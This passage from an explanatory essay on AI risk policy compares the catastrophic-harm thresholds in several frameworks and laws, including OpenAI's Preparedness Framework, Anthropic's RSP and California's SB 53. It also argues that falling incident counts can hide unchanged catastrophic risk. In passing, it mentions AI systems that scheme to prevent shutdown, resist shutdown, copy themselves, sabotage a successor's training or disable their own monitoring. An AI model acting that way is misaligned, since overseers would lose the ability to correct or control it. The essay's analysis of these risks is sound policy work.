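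The best choice in the table is to deploy now with a working way to withdraw the system. That option is therefore valuable, and a limited release can be better than a ban. The danger is believing the option exists when it doesn't. A government might be unable to switch the system off because it has forgotten how to run the service without it, or because a scheming system prevents it. Either would reduce the value of deploying now from 90 (the bottom row) to 30 (the top row).

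Option value doesn't always favour delay. If people do no research during the extra time, $q$ is zero and they bear the losses from delay without gaining any option value. Watching a scheming system behave well might teach them almost nothing, so they would need other ways to examine it. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment that AI would have found, and the calculation should include them.

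The example uses a finite loss of 300, so it is a poor model of extinction. But the finite loss is also an advantage over the ruin argument, because it shows that a modest, irreversible harm is enough to justify waiting, without assuming infinite losses or claiming that disaster is inevitable.

### Where current rules draw the line

Company and government rules for the most serious AI risks differ widely in how large a harm has to be to count and in whether it matters that people can repair it.

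OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI puts a kind of capability on its main tracking list only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains the last criterion as harm that people feel immediately, or that is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

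Because of the "or" in the criterion, a cyberattack that kills thousands of people at once qualifies even if engineers can restore every system. A slow harm qualifies only if people can't feasibly remedy it, so a gradual but repairable decline in public institutions wouldn't qualify, however large it was.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that the framework covers only specific, named threats that meet all the criteria. His objection is strongest for the criterion that a threat be measurable, since a permanent loss of control could be very hard to measure in advance. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of capabilities that don't yet qualify but still need research. That list includes an AI system's ability to undermine its own safeguards, copy itself and resist shutdown.

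OpenAI's framework sets limits in advance. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It could do this without waiting for Astra to cause harm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said that month it was rewriting the framework, so the thresholds may change.

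The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has no general numerical threshold. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its benchmark for new chemical and biological weapons is the consequences of COVID-19, a very large harm that humanity survived.

The policy's treatment of sabotage is closer to the distinction between harm and catastrophe. It covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". An AI system that secretly altered its successor's training might meet this description without doing visible damage at the time. According to the policy, irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, presumably because people can correct the sabotage they find.

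Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't do this. It expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, and says it can't commit to all of its industry-wide recommendations while competitors ignore them. The first version of its policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that version to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

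California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in damage. The definition applies whether or not the damage can be repaired, so it covers both human extinction and an outage that causes more than \$1 billion in damage but is fixed in a week.

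The harm also has to come from a single incident. A thousand incidents that killed 40 people each would kill 40,000 in total, but none would meet the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law covers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade their developers' control.

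California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections. Publishing a risk assessment can help before anything goes wrong. Incident reports are better suited to harms that leave people time to respond, even though the law focuses on catastrophe.

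New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in damage, and lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no numerical threshold. It covers "systemic" risks and lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the characteristics that can contribute to such a risk.

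| Rule | Severity threshold | Does reversibility count? | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only for harms that people don't feel immediately | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No general number; the most severe harms, such as existential threats | Yes, for sabotage by AI systems | Risk reports, safety goals and safeguards; industry-wide limits that Anthropic recommends but doesn't guarantee |
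| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, in one incident | No | Published frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 version, since amended) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in damage | No | Safety plans and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | No number; significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | Yes, as one characteristic among several | Risk assessment and mitigation before release and afterwards |

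One company can be subject to several of these thresholds at once. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, but still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation. When a company reports that it has assessed "catastrophic risk", readers therefore need to know whose definition it used, because the term can mean anything from fifty injuries to the end of civilisation.

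A low threshold can be reasonable because harms that kill more than 50 people matter in themselves. They will also probably happen more often than existential harms, so a law can be used to gather evidence about them. But a rule that reduces these harms may not reduce the chance of unrecoverable loss by the same proportion.

### Fewer incidents, same danger

An AI safety tool can prevent small harms without making a catastrophe less likely, much as non-slip flooring prevents falls in the factory but doesn't fix the faulty boiler. Suppose that AI agents across a country cause 2,000 small harms a year, and that a separate process carries a 0.1% chance each year of an unrecoverable loss. A new tool could prevent 90% of the small harms and leave that 0.1% chance unchanged.

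Customers are better off, and a chart showing incidents down to 200 a year looks like a great success. But the chance of unrecoverable loss is still 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century.

People may then make matters worse by acting on the chart. Suppose they use five times as many agents because the agents now seem safe, and both kinds of risk grow in proportion. Small harms rise to 1,000 a year, which is still half the original number. The risk of unrecoverable loss rises to five times what it was, reaching 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century.

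Taleb and colleagues describe a similar misreading before the financial crash of 2008. Economic data had been so stable since the 1980s that people called the period "the great moderation", and those who relied on past statistics took this as evidence of safety. Meanwhile, financial firms had become so dependent on one another that one failure could spread everywhere.

The incident chart can show whether tools against file deletion work. To learn whether a tool has changed the chance of unrecoverable loss, people would need to check whether it blocks any of the routes to that loss. For example, they could test whether an agent can still disable its own monitoring or gain access to systems that nobody could take back from it. The tool might block none of these routes even in a year with no reported incidents.
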